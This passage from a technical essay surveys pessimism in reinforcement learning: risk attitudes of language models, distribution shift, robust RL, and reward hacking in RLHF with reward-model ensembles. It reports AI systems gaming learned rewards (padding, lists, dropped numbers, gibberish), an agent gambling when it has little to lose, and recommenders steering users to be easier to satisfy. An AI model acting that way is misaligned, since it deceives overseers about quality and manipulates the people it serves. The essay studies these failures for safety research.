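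Character training also had side effects. The larger Gemma model was too cautious on every question that tested whether it had learned the intended amount of risk aversion. All four models showed a stronger preference for immediate reward, while their general capabilities changed little. Dhoot and colleagues tested models with between 9 and 31 billion parameters, so how the method would work on much larger models is uncertain.

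Without special training, most recent systems seem to be growing less risk-averse. Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, offered language models a choice between a fixed number of tokens and an even chance of 20 tokens or none. The estimated fixed amount at which a model was indifferent between the two rose from 7.57 tokens for GPT-4.1 to 9.49 for GPT-5.6, a level they count as risk-neutral. Claude Opus 5 was more risk-averse, and Claude Opus 5.5 often refused to choose.

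The models apparently shifted towards neutrality because they increasingly calculate expected value, even when the stakes involve legal or moral constraints. But Mikaelson and colleagues used only even odds, so we can't tell from their results how these models would treat a tiny chance of catastrophe. They also warn that a model's answers to questions about lotteries may not predict how it behaves when it acts on its own.

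### Little left to lose

An agent can become risk-averse or risk-seeking even if it was designed only to maximise its total reward. Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints*, studied *survival bandits*, in which an agent has a budget that rises and falls with its rewards. If the budget reaches zero, the agent must stop. It does not bear any loss beyond that point, although its human employer may.

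One example is an AI assistant whose budget is a user's remaining patience. It can ask a vague question, give a moderate answer or give a very detailed one. The question always earns 1 point. The moderate answer earns 10 with probability 0.9 and loses 20 with probability 0.1, for an average of 7. The detailed answer earns 10 with probability 0.95 but loses 100 with probability 0.05, for an average of 4.5.

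When plenty of patience remains, the assistant gives the moderate answer. But if it has only 10 points left and one more answer to give, it cannot lose more than 10. The moderate answer is then worth 8 to the assistant and the detailed one 9, so it gives the detailed answer and ignores most of the harm that could follow.

The choice changes if the user has little patience but the assistant still has many answers to give. Losing the user would forfeit the later rewards, so the assistant asks harmless questions until the user has enough patience for it to take a risk. In this example, it avoids the detailed answer when the number of steps remaining is above a threshold somewhere between 100 and 200. A small budget can therefore lead to caution or recklessness, depending on how much future reward the agent still expects.

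This is relevant to the proposal to pay AIs. An AI that expects developers to replace it tomorrow has little to lose by gambling today, whereas a long series of credible payments gives it a reason to be careful. The assistant knows all the probabilities, so ambiguity aversion does not explain its behaviour. Planning for the worst model would therefore not remove its incentive to gamble.

Increasing the penalty for a disastrous answer doesn't help either. With a budget of 10, the assistant loses 10 whether the penalty is 100 or a million. Jarne Ornia and colleagues find that designers can instead increase the rewards for outcomes of a safer action, provided that this action shares no possible outcomes with the harmful one. Maximin has a similar problem when returns have a lowest possible value. If failing at its task and killing everyone both score 0, an agent choosing between them has no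 reason to prefer failing.

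## Changes the agent causes and changes that come from outside

An agent can limit agent-induced shift by choosing familiar actions, but it can't prevent exogenous shift this way. In their paper on adaptive priors, Ni and colleagues similarly distinguish gaps in a dataset from changes in the environment after the data were collected. The usual argument for pessimism deals only with the gaps.

To see why, let $\hat T$ be the estimated target for a state-action pair, $T_{\text{old}}$ the correct target in the environment that produced the data, and $T_{\text{new}}$ the correct target after a change. Then

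$$|\hat T-T_{\text{new}}|\ \le\ |\hat T-T_{\text{old}}|+|T_{\text{old}}-T_{\text{new}}|$$

A valid uncertainty penalty is at least as large as the first term on the right, which shrinks as records accumulate. The second term is the change itself, and the old records put no limit on it. Jin and colleagues' guarantee for pessimistic value iteration assumes that the policy will run in the environment that produced the data, so it omits the second term.

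### A vehicle in the snow

Suppose a vehicle trained on dry roads meets snow and sees an obstacle ahead. It can brake hard or ease off early. A few records of loose gravel happen to have taught its value network that easing off is better on slippery ground:

| Action | Estimated value | After an equal penalty of 5 | After a penalty based on familiarity | True value on snow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
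| Brake hard | 7 | 2 | 7 − 1 = 6 | 1 |
| Ease off | 8 | 3 | 8 − 4 = 4 | 6 |

If the snow makes every action equally unfamiliar, each action gets the same penalty. Subtracting 5 from both values doesn't change their order, so pessimism doesn't help the vehicle choose between them. The vehicle slows down only because its original estimates already ranked slowing down higher.

The penalties may also differ between actions. Drivers in the data often braked hard for obstacles and rarely eased off, so a penalty like CQL's, which depends on an action's share of the records, can be larger for easing off than for braking hard, even on snow. Pessimism then makes the vehicle brake hard, and it may skid, when it would have eased off without any penalty.

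Black ice is worse if the sensors can't detect it. The vehicle then appears to be in a familiar state, so the penalty is small for every action and gives no warning.

An agent can avoid some outside changes if it learns of them early enough. A vehicle that receives a snow forecast can stay in the garage, which is familiar and safe. It no longer has that option if the forecast arrives an hour later, when the vehicle is already on a mountain road.

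Cohen and Hutter's theorem on unprecedented events doesn't solve this problem, because it limits only what the agent's actions cause. If the agent has a model in which any action on snow ends all reward, every action on snow has a worst-case value of zero, and the agent defers to its mentor. The theorem doesn't cover what the mentor does next, and a mentor may not be able to take over halfway through a skid.

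### Pessimism and imitation on new levels

Most tests of offline algorithms in new environments involve milder changes than snow. *The Generalization Gap in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Mediratta, You and colleagues, 2024) introduced the first benchmark of this kind. The benchmark uses Procgen, a set of 16 simple video games in which a program generates the levels. For each game, the offline algorithms learned from a million transitions that a fully trained agent had produced on 200 levels, then played levels they had not seen.

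Imitation had the highest average score, ahead of BCQ, CQL and IQL. At least one of those three beat imitation in only four of the 16 games. Results for five games, with the score on training levels before the arrow and the score on new levels after it, show how much they varied:

| Game | Imitation | CQL | IQL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climber | 8.3 → 4.9 | 1.9 → 1.0 | 5.2 → 2.3 |
| Miner | 12.4 → 7.9 | 7.0 → 2.2 | 8.5 → 1.7 |
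| Fruitbot | 27.4 → 21.2 | 19.4 → 17.0 | 27.5 → 25.2 |
| Bossfight | 7.2 → 5.9 | 8.6 → 8.1 | 8.5 → 7.6 |
| Starpilot | 20.9 → 17.7 | 26.4 → 22.4 | 24.1 → 22.9 |

In Climber, CQL had already failed on the training levels, so its low score on new ones is weak evidence about how well pessimism generalises. The Miner results are stronger evidence against the pessimistic algorithms, because CQL lost 68% of its training score on new levels and imitation lost only 36%. In Fruitbot, however, IQL matched imitation on the training levels and did better on the new ones.

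Mediratta and colleagues also mixed the expert's records with those of an agent half as good. Pessimistic algorithms usually do well with such data, and on a single level they matched or beat imitation in most games. But with 200 training levels, imitation again scored best on average on new levels. Average scores dropped by a similar amount from training levels to new ones for all the methods, which suggests that the pessimistic algorithms had more trouble learning from many levels at once than transferring what they had learned.

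A test on WebShop, a simulated online shop with more than a million products, gave a similar result. Agents trained on human demonstrations followed new shopping instructions better when they learned by imitation than when they learned with BCQ or CQL.

More varied data helped far more than additional data of the same kind. With the dataset fixed at a million transitions, raising the number of training levels from 200 to as many as 100,000 greatly improved scores on new levels. Collecting ten million transitions from the same 200 levels raised scores only slightly and hardly changed the gap between scores on training levels and scores on new ones.

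Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Provable Zero-Shot Generalization in Offline Reinforcement Learning* that pooling causes trouble when records don't identify the environment they came from, because the learner then can't distinguish the pooled dataset from data produced by a single average environment. Their example has two environments and three actions. Two of the actions look excellent because the data collectors took each one only in the environment where it works. A policy that chooses between them earns 0 on average across the environments, while the third action, which looks worthless in the records, would earn 0.5.

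More data would make a pessimistic learner's error worse, since it would shrink the penalties on the two misleading actions. But the example doesn't explain why imitation won on Procgen. An imitator would also mostly take those two actions, because they make up most of the records, and would earn almost no reward.

Wang and colleagues' remedy is to keep the environments separate, calculate a pessimistic value for each policy in each one, and choose the policy with the best average. Up to constants, the loss in new environments is then at most

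$$\sqrt{\frac{\log\mathcal N}{n}}+\bar\Gamma$$

where $n$ is the number of training environments and $\mathcal N$ measures the size of the policy class. To get $\bar\Gamma$, one adds up the expected penalties along the path of the policy that is truly best on average, and then averages these totals over the training environments. Increasing $n$ from 200 to 20,000 divides the first term by ten, while more records from the same environments reduce only the second. This agrees with the Procgen results on variety. However, the bound assumes that new environments come from the same distribution as the training ones, and it concerns the average result across them. It therefore covers an unfamiliar dry road, but not snow in a place where no training road had any.

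### Where the penalty falls

Unequal penalties caused the wrong choice in the snow example, and a recent experiment shows the same effect in a simulated robot arm. Weltevrede, Spaan and Böhmer (2026), in *Generalization in offline RL*, trained a network on an arm whose shoulder could be at any of four points around a circle, then tested it at other points. Turning the whole scene doesn't change which action is best, so a good solution should treat rotated states alike. They deliberately lowered the training values in two ways, either respecting this symmetry or breaking it, and measured the return at new shoulder positions:

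| Largest reduction in value | Symmetric pessimism | Asymmetric pessimism |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| 0.1 | 0.92 | 0.73 |
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.68 |
| 10 | 0.99 | 0.23 |

Symmetric pessimism did no harm even when it was ten times as large as the best possible return, which is about 1. Weltevrede and colleagues prove that, for very wide networks, symmetric pessimism of any size can still allow optimal performance in new environments, provided that the best action's value remains far enough above the values of the others.

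In offline learning, the data determine where penalties apply, and real data are seldom symmetric. With records from only one shoulder position, IQL scored between 0.32 and 0.49 across three levels of data quality. When Weltevrede and colleagues also trained its policy to give the same output after a quarter turn, it scored between 0.85 and 0.98. This training requires the designer to know the symmetry in advance, as a driver knows that braking should depend on snow on the road but not on the colour of the car ahead.

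*Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Sampling* argues that pessimistic penalties sacrifice generalisation to unrecorded parts of the same environment. For new environments, the results are mixed. Imitation beat the older pessimistic algorithms on average in the Procgen and WebShop tests, but the robot arm results show that a large amount of pessimism does not always hurt. Training inside a learned world model is another alternative to pessimism. *Imagined Autocurricula* (2025) reports that agents trained this way outperformed offline algorithms on new levels of seven Procgen games.

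### Robots under changed physics

Other researchers change the physics. *Cross-Domain Energy-Guided Diffusion Generation for Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning* (2026) multiplies a simulated robot's gravity or friction by factors from 0.1 to 5. Cutting friction to a tenth is perhaps the closest of these tests to snow.

*Dual-Robust Cross-Domain Offline Reinforcement Learning Against Dynamics Shifts* (2025) compares IQL with DROCO, a method designed to withstand changed dynamics. In one set of 16 tasks, DROCO averaged 80.6 and IQL 67.4. DROCO scored higher in every task, though by only 0.1 in one of them. In these tasks, DROCO therefore handled changed dynamics better than IQL's ordinary pessimism did.

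These tasks pair a dataset from the original environment with one from the changed environment. *Target-Aligned Bellman Backup for Cross-domain Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise supplies 5,000 transitions from robots with altered friction, restricted joints or different bodies. A vehicle that has never driven in snow has no such data, so scores on these tasks are weak evidence of how it would handle snow the first time.

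### Allowing for a change in advance

*Distributionally robust* learning prepares for a change by making the uncertainty set large enough to contain it. *Improved Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with KL Uncertainty Sets* (2026) studies sets of models close to a nominal one, such as a simulator. If $P_0$ is the nominal model, a common version of the set is

$$\mathcal P(\delta)=\left\{P:\ D\left(P(\cdot\mid s,a)\,\|\,P_0(\cdot\mid s,a)\right)\le\delta\ \text{ for every } (s,a)\right\}$$

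where $D$ is the KL divergence. The agent then chooses the maximin policy over this set. An ordinary offline uncertainty set shrinks as data accumulate, because it represents doubt about the environment that produced them. The radius $\delta$ represents a possible difference between that environment and the one the agent will meet, so it stays the same even with unlimited data.

In the vehicle example, suppose hard braking is worth 10 if the tyres grip and −20 if they skid, while easing off is worth 6 either way. The chance of a skid is 1% on dry roads and 30% on snow. The radius then determines what the vehicle does:

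| Radius $\delta$ | Highest skid probability in the set | Worst-case value of braking hard | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 9.7 | Brake hard |
| 0.1 | 8% | 7.6 | Brake hard |
| 0.78 | 30% | 1.0 | Ease off |

The switch happens at a radius of about 0.23. A vehicle with a larger radius handles the snow correctly, but it also eases off on dry roads and loses 3.7 points each time. The designer can't determine the right radius from dry-road records and needs other knowledge, such as measurements of how tyres grip on snow.

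If the changed environment lies inside the set, the policy's return there is at least its worst-case value. Sample complexity theorems give the number of samples from the nominal model that the learner needs to find a nearly optimal robust policy. Neither result applies to a change larger than $\delta$. If the designer chose $\delta = 0.1$ and it snows, the vehicle brakes hard and earns 1 on average, although its worst-case value was 7.6.

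A set of this form only varies the probabilities of outcomes, so it doesn't protect against a change in what counts as a good outcome. A KL set also can't include skids if the simulator gives them zero probability. But this form lets the adversary change each state-action pair separately, so the worst model can have ice exactly where braking matters most and dry road everywhere else. That makes the agent more cautious than real weather would justify.

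Robust learners also have stricter data requirements. *Sample-Efficient Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Online Interaction* (2025) explains that a robust learner must estimate the whole nominal transition model to find the worst case, while an ordinary learner can use samples to estimate a policy's performance directly. Cohen and Hutter criticise older robust methods for assuming roughly equal accuracy everywhere, which would require the agent to observe every failure it is supposed to avoid.

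Some later guarantees assume instead that the nominal environment covers the states that matter in the worst case. *ORVIT* (2025) argues that nobody may know in advance whether this is true, and gives guarantees that don't need the assumption when agents learn by interaction. For example, stranded cars may be common in snow but almost absent from dry-road records, even though the vehicle's plan in snow depends on how it deals with them.

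### Changing the people the agent deals with

An agent can cause some changes indirectly, by changing how other people behave. Suppose a fleet of automated vehicles always brakes for pedestrians. In 10,000 records from human drivers, 1% of people waiting at the kerb stepped out in front of the car. Once pedestrians learn that the automated vehicles always stop, 20% step out. The fleet caused this increase, although it took only familiar actions.

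A penalty computed from the old records doesn't reflect the change. Braking for a waiting pedestrian is common in the data, so the penalty stays small. The estimated chance of stepping out in those records is 1%, with a standard error of only 0.1 percentage points, so the agent remains confident in that estimate even though its own behaviour has made it wrong.

The penalty might rise if the state included how often vehicles had recently given way, because the fleet's long run of yielding would be unlike anything in the data. But someone would have to think to record this before the problem appeared.

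Perdomo and co-authors (2020) call predictions that influence what they predict *performative*. In *Performative Prediction*, they prove that repeatedly retraining a model on data that its previous version helped to produce converges on a single model if the population reacts weakly enough and the training problem is well behaved. That model is the best one for the population it produces, but another model might do better on the population that it would produce.

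*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) describes a worse possibility. A system that recommends articles can raise its score by predicting its users better or by changing them into users who are easier to satisfy, though its designers may intend only the first. In the paper's experiments, adding an outer layer of learning that selected among learners could lead to the second kind of behaviour.

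Pessimism could strengthen this incentive. Suppose a user with varied tastes is worth 0.8 to the system, with an uncertainty penalty of 0.3 because few records resemble that user. A user who reads only celebrity news is worth 0.7, with a penalty of 0.05. A system that ignored the penalties would leave the first user alone. A pessimistic system subtracts them and compares 0.5 with 0.65, so it gains by steering the first user towards celebrity news, and it can do this using only familiar recommendations.

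New records can reveal such changes. If 1% of pedestrians still stepped out, the chance that five or more of the next 100 would do so would be about 0.3%, so the fleet's operator could detect a rise to 20% almost at once. Retraining on these records would correct the prediction but also make the new behaviour part of the training distribution. If the share of pedestrians who step out doubled each month from 1%, it would pass 30% in five months. If the operator retrained after each doubling, the penalty would treat the latest level as normal each time.

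## Pessimism about a learned reward

When a language model writes, its dynamics are fully known, because the state is the text so far and adding a word extends it. Only the quality of the finished response is uncertain. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) points out that pessimism about language models therefore has to concern the reward.

### Training against predicted approval

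Nobody can write down a formula for a helpful answer or a good summary, so developers estimate one from people's judgements. The usual method is *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF. It starts with a language model that has already learned to predict text and imitate example responses. People compare pairs of responses to the same prompt and mark the better one. A *reward model*, typically a copy of the language model with a new final layer that outputs a single number, then learns to predict their choices. If it gives two responses scores of $r_1$ and $r_2$, the predicted probability that people prefer the first is

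$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_1-r_2)}}$$

A lead of one point corresponds to a probability of 73%, and a lead of two points to 88%. In the last stage, reinforcement learning adjusts the language model to produce responses with high scores. A simpler method, *best-of-n*, leaves the language model unchanged, generates $n$ responses to each prompt and returns the one with the highest score.

Both methods search for high scores, so both find responses that the reward model overrates. Suppose one response in 1,000 is worthless but contains a trick that gives it a higher score than any honest response. A batch of 16 responses includes such a response only 1.6% of the time, so the selected response is usually the best of 16 honest ones. A batch of 1,000 includes one 63% of the time, and a batch of 5,000 almost always does. As $n$ grows, the score of the selected response keeps rising, while its true quality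 rises at first and then collapses.

This is *reward hacking*, or scoring highly on a reward in ways the designers did not want. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) used a reward model to choose among a language model's answers to problems from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. As the number of answers grew, accuracy peaked at 79.3% and then fell to 71.5% with 512 answers.

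Reinforcement learning can do more damage, because each update moves the language model's responses further from those that people compared. This causes a distribution shift in the reward model's inputs. *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* (Gleave and Irving, 2022) cites an early case in which training produced gibberish with high scores. Developers usually subtract a KL penalty that grows as the language model departs from its starting point, but this also discourages beneficial changes.

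### Blocking one member's mistake

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained several reward models and compared three ways of combining their scores. One takes the mean. Another takes the minimum, which amounts to planning for the worst case over an uncertainty set of reward models. The remaining rule subtracts a multiple of the variance from the mean:

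$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} r_i-\lambda\,\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\left(r_i-\bar r\right)^2$$

where $r_i$ is the score from member $i$ and $\bar r$ is the mean. Suppose an ensemble of three rates three summaries of a news article, and $\lambda=0.5$:

| Summary | True quality | Three scores | Mean | Minimum | Mean minus half the variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain and accurate | 6 | 5, 6, 7 | 6 | 5 | 5.7 |
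| Off topic | 3 | 15, 3, 3 | 7 | 3 | −9 |
| Padded with repetition | 2 | 8, 9, 10 | 9 | 8 | 8.7 |

One member scores the off-topic summary far too high, which raises its mean score above the plain summary's, but it loses under the minimum and the variance penalty. All three members score the padded summary too high, and it wins under every rule. Their scores for it vary no more than their scores for the plain summary, so its variance penalty is no larger.

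Taking the minimum also requires scores on a common scale, which human comparisons alone do not provide. Adding 100 to one member's scores for every response to a prompt would not change its predictions, which depend only on differences between scores. But that member would then never set the minimum, so it could not lower the score of a bad response. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, prevented this by adding a term to the training objective that pulls the two scores in each comparison towards a sum of zero.

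### The first ensemble experiments

Coste and colleagues needed a measure of true quality that they could apply to millions of responses, so they used a 7-billion-parameter reward model in place of people. This "gold" model compared pairs of responses, and five much smaller reward models learned from its choices. In some experiments, they reversed a quarter of those choices to imitate disagreement among human raters.

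In best-of-n selection, the ensembles improved the gold score by up to about 30% over a single reward model, or about 75% with the reversed labels. With the minimum or the variance penalty, the gold score did not decline even when the best of 12,500 responses was selected, but with the mean it declined when the labels were noisy.

Reward hacking was harder to prevent with reinforcement learning. Pessimism reduced it, but preventing it also required a small KL penalty. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which noticeably lowered performance.

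These results were encouraging, but the experiments defined quality by the gold score, so they could not detect a hack that also earned a high gold score. Eisenstein and colleagues used human comparisons instead and reached a less favourable conclusion. They pretrained a language model from scratch five times with different random seeds, then made five reward models from each, for a total of 25 per task and model size. This let them compare ensembles whose members came from different pretraining runs with ensembles whose members came from the same run.

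The 25 reward models were almost equally accurate on ordinary test data, but when two models from different pretraining runs scored the same 16 responses, they gave their highest scores to different responses more than half the time. In best-of-n summarisation with the largest reward models, the selected summary beat one from the original language model in 85.3% of cases with a single reward model, 87.3% with the mean score of an ensemble from one pretraining run, and 90% with the mean score of an ensemble from five runs. Ensembles that used the minimum score generally did worse than those that used other rules, unlike in the study by Coste and colleagues.

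A larger reward model trained on the same human comparisons judged these contests, so it could have shared the ensemble's errors. When Eisenstein and colleagues used a separate language model as the judge, they found more reward hacking after reinforcement learning.

### Hacks that every member rewards

Eisenstein and colleagues then examined how reinforcement learning had changed the responses. When they trained for helpfulness, about half of the answers became lists, compared with about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the human data. When they trained for summary quality, the summaries doubled in length, and so did the passages copied from the source. When they trained for factual accuracy, the summaries became shorter and left out numbers, presumably because a vague summary contains fewer claims that could be wrong.

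The ensemble in these tests averaged its five members' rewards. Only three of the members raised the share of responses formatted as lists to about half when used alone, so a stricter rule than averaging might have limited that habit. It would have been less likely to limit the changes in length and the missing numbers, which appeared with every member. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensembles estimate uncertainty well for borderline cases but underestimate it far from the training data. Reinforcement learning moves responses far from that data, where all the members can extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

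Gleave and Irving found earlier evidence of shared errors. They built ensembles from a single pretrained language model, giving each copy a new random final layer and a different sample of the human comparisons. If disagreement showed where the ensemble was unreliable, labelling the comparisons with the most disagreement should have improved it more than labelling random ones. With 4,096 comparisons to label, choosing them by disagreement made no significant difference.

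To measure the errors directly, they trained a reward model on all the human data, treated its predictions as the truth, and trained ensembles on labels drawn from them. The rank correlation between an ensemble's disagreement and its error was 0.25 with three members and at most 0.36 with 42, which means disagreement accounted for at most about 13% of the variation in error. The predicted probabilities were still accurate on average, so a reward model can pass an ordinary calibration test even when its ensemble's disagreement is a poor guide to particular mistakes.

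Gleave and Irving suspect that the members are too similar because they begin as copies of one language model. Starting from copies greatly reduces the number of human comparisons needed. At five minutes each, 100,000 comparisons would take one person more than four years of full-time work, and training from scratch would require far more. But the shared starting point also makes the members generalise in the same ways. Pretraining the members separately helped in experiments by Eisenstein and colleagues, but those members still used the same kind of network and learned from the same text and human judgements.

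Some newer methods still rely on disagreement. Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, reduces an agent's rewards where its value estimates or its simulated human raters disagree, and reports up to 93.6% less reward hacking in small grid worlds. The method assumes that uncertainty puts an upper limit on the reward's error. This assumption is doubtful for language reward models, where uncertainty is only weakly correlated with error.

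### One formula for the mean, the variance penalty and the minimum

Choosing a different aggregation rule cannot remove a shared error, and a formula that Hahami and colleagues derived in June 2026 makes this easy to see. As in the soft version of worst-case planning, an adversary pays for each unit of KL divergence. Here the price is $\beta$, and the adversary shifts weight from members with high scores to members with low ones. If the members start with equal weights, the adversary's best choice gives a response the score

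$$\tilde r=-\beta\log\left(\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}e^{-r_i/\beta}\right)$$

When $\beta$ is very large, the penalty for shifting weight is too high for the adversary to shift any, and $\tilde r$ equals the mean. As $\beta$ approaches zero, the adversary can put all the weight on the lowest score, so $\tilde r$ becomes the minimum. In between, $\tilde r$ is approximately the variance penalty with $\lambda=1/(2\beta)$. The match is exact if the scores are normally distributed, and otherwise the formula has further terms.

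The off-topic summary has scores of 15, 3 and 3. At $\beta=10$, the adversary cuts the weight of the member that overrates it from 33% to 13%, which gives the summary $\tilde r = 5.65$. This is lower than the plain summary's 5.97, so the plain summary wins until $\beta$ rises above about 14, when the off-topic summary overtakes it.

At $\beta=1$, the off-topic summary gets 3.4 from the full formula but −9 from the matching variance penalty. The lowest of the three members' scores is 3, so no weighted average of them could be −9. The variance penalty is too large because three scores with one extreme value are far from normally distributed. Hahami and colleagues show the same problem in an ensemble of ten, where eight members rate a response highly and two flag it.

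They nevertheless recommend the variance penalty as a default for small ensembles, because the further terms are even harder to estimate. With five members, the variance estimate already has a typical error of about 71%. They also propose setting $\beta$ to the weight of the KL penalty on the language model, which would leave one fewer setting to tune, though they acknowledge that the two weights serve different purposes. The paper contains no experiments, so whether this choice works well in training is an open question.

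If every member's score rises by the same amount $c$, the formula's output also rises by exactly $c$, whatever the value of $\beta$. Each member scores the padded summary three points above the plain one, so the padded summary still scores three points higher at every level of pessimism.

### Why extra judges add so little

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove a more general limit. No calculation on the scores of several judges can detect an error that all the judges share, because they would give the same scores to a better response that they judged correctly.

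They also work out how much averaging helps when errors are partly shared. If $J$ judges have errors with the same variance $\sigma^2$ and an average correlation of $\rho$, the variance of the average error is

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{J_{\text{eff}}},\qquad J_{\text{eff}}=\frac{J}{1+(J-1)\rho}$$

$J_{\text{eff}}$ is the number of independent judges whose average would be equally reliable. The expected disagreement among the judges is $\sigma^2\frac{J-1}{J}(1-\rho)$, which shrinks as $\rho$ rises. More correlated errors therefore make the average less reliable while making it appear more certain.

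In a test with real reward models, four judges were equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones. If the judges' errors had equal variance, this would correspond to a correlation of about 0.56 between those errors, and even an unlimited number of such judges would be equivalent to only 1.8 independent ones.

When a search picks the highest average score from $K$ responses, the expected overstatement of the winner's quality, leaving aside any error common to all responses to the prompt, is at most

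$$\sqrt{\frac{2\sigma^2\log K}{J_{\text{eff}}}}$$

With $\sigma=1$ and $J_{\text{eff}}=1.5$, the limit is 2.1 for 32 responses and 4.3 for a million. Unlimited judges of the same kind would lower these figures by only 9%. The limit grows this slowly with $K$ only if large errors are about as rare as under a normal distribution. Training a language model against the judges can break that condition by making the judges' worst errors common.

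Afrin and Shihab also compared six ways of using five judges, including the mean, the minimum, a variance-based penalty and the best single judge. The judges chose among 32 answers to each of 120 mathematics problems. No method reliably selected more correct answers than the mean, which selected a correct answer for 10% of the problems. About 37% of the problems had a correct answer among the 32. The language model that wrote the answers was weak, and 120 problems are too few to reveal small differences. Using all five judges did raise the share of correct selections by 2.8 percentage points over the average single judge.

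Detecting a shared error requires evidence from outside the ensemble, such as the correct answer to a mathematics problem. Open-ended questions may have no correct answer. When Afrin and Shihab used two additional reward models as outside checks, the models' rankings had a correlation of 0.42 on mathematics and −0.21 on open-ended prompts.

### Training a reward model to score the policy low

Another approach enlarges the uncertainty set from a few trained networks to every reward function that fits the human comparisons. Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, search this larger set with a method called PET. It looks for a reward model $r$ that solves

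$$\min_{r}\ \max_{\pi}\ \left[J_r(\pi)-J_r(\pi_{\text{ref}})\right]+\eta\,L(r)$$

Here $J_r(\pi)$ is the average score of the policy's responses under $r$, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a language model that imitates example responses, and $L(r)$ measures how badly $r$ predicts the human comparisons. The weight $\eta$ limits the pessimism, because a reward model that contradicts the comparisons has a large loss.

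In each round of training, PET takes the response that the current reward model scores highest out of 64 responses to a prompt. It then lowers that response's score relative to the score of a response from the reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, while keeping the reward model's predictions close to the human choices. RAMBO trains a dynamics model in much the same way. After PET has finished, ordinary reinforcement learning trains a language model on the resulting scores.

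Unlike the minimum over a fixed ensemble, PET can sometimes correct an error that all ordinary reward models share. If the human comparisons contain few padded summaries, lowering the score of padding hardly affects how well the reward model fits them, so PET can lower it as soon as padded responses start to win. But if the raters preferred padding, the comparisons would keep its score high.

Xu and colleagues tested PET on summarisation and measured how often a language model's summaries beat human-written ones:

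| Reward model | With a KL penalty | Without a KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40.2% | 7.2% |
| Pessimistic | 36.0% | 40.8% |

Without the KL penalty, training on the ordinary reward failed badly, while training on the pessimistic reward gave the best result in the table. The model trained on the pessimistic reward had moved far from its starting point, with a KL divergence of 114 compared with about 10 in the runs with the penalty, so a large departure does not have to mean reward hacking. However, it beat the ordinary method with a KL penalty by only 0.6 percentage points. The gain was larger on a task of writing positive film reviews, where the true reward was known. PET scored 98.3, compared with 91.8 for the ordinary method and 95.0 for the best alternative.

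The evidence comes from language models with about a billion parameters, and another language model judged the summaries, so a hack that fooled the judge would have counted as a success. Xu and colleagues also prove that the trained policy does nearly as well as any comparable policy that the data cover, on the assumption that the network can represent the true reward. Their bound contains the factor

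$$\frac{(1+e^{R})^2}{4\sqrt N}$$

for $N$ comparisons and rewards between $-R$ and $R$. With $R=5$ and the 92,858 training comparisons that Gleave and Irving used for summarisation, this factor alone is about 18. No two policies can differ by more than 10 on that scale, so the theorem would guarantee nothing.

### Penalising unusual responses

Yu and colleagues replaced disagreement with a test of familiarity, which they call *caution*. They train a second network to reproduce the reward model's internal features on typical responses. This network should make larger errors on unfamiliar responses, so best-of-n selection uses the score

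$$r(x,y)-\lambda\left\|P(x,y)-T(x,y)\right\|^2$$

where $T$ stands for the reward model's features for response $y$ to prompt $x$, and $P$ for the second network's prediction of them. A response can receive a large penalty even if every reward model would overrate it.

They trained the second network only on answers to GSM8K problems, then also tested it on MATH-500, a set of harder mathematics problems, and on varied reasoning tasks from BIG-Bench Hard. With 512 answers to choose from, the accuracies were:

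| Test | Reward model alone | Penalty alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 71.5% | 80.3% | 81.1% |
| MATH-500 | 8.5% | 11.9% | 10.1% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 1.7% | 22.1% | 11.0% |

On the two harder tests, choosing the most typical answer without using the reward model worked best. Pessimism could limit the damage from a bad reward model on these tests, but removing the reward model limited it more. A designer would need outside evidence of quality to know which approach would work better.

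Part of the improvement may come from penalising answers that lack the expected format. In one example, a long, wrong answer had the highest reward among 1,000 and fell to 996th after the penalty. It hadn't given its final answer in the required form, which Yu and colleagues think made it look unfamiliar. The penalty also depends on a network that reproduces the reward model's features less accurately for unfamiliar responses. Accuracy with 512 answers tended to fall slightly with larger, more accurate networks, because they reproduced the features of unfamiliar responses too.

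Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, apply a similar idea during reinforcement learning. They train a reward model to compress each response, keeping only the features that predict human preference. Across four language models and 15 datasets, hacked responses lay far from ordinary ones in this compressed representation. Their method penalises that distance, which they prove is equivalent to a form of pessimism within the representation. They used GPT-4 to identify the hacked responses, so hacks that GPT-4 missed did not count in the comparison.

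Both penalties work only if hacks look unusual. A well-organised summary with one invented statistic may be very close to a typical summary, and if the raters never checked the figures, their ratings didn't train the reward model to score it lower.

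## Pessimism about which goal was intended

Most pessimistic algorithms account for uncertainty about an action's effects but assume that the reward correctly represents what people want. If the reward is wrong, caution about an action's effects doesn't correct it. The clinic's agent, rewarded for recovery after thirty days, would respond to uncertainty about a drug by choosing treatments with more dependable thirty-day results, but it would still have no reason to protect patients' kidneys.

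Such caution can even make a wrong goal more harmful, because the agent makes fewer of the mistakes that might have stopped it from achieving that goal. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2025) cites a similar warning about methods that make an agent more capable in new situations without ensuring it has learned the right goal. Staying close to well-chosen data can make up for wrong rewards, but only if the data contain little harmful behaviour.

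### Doubt about outcomes and doubt about aims

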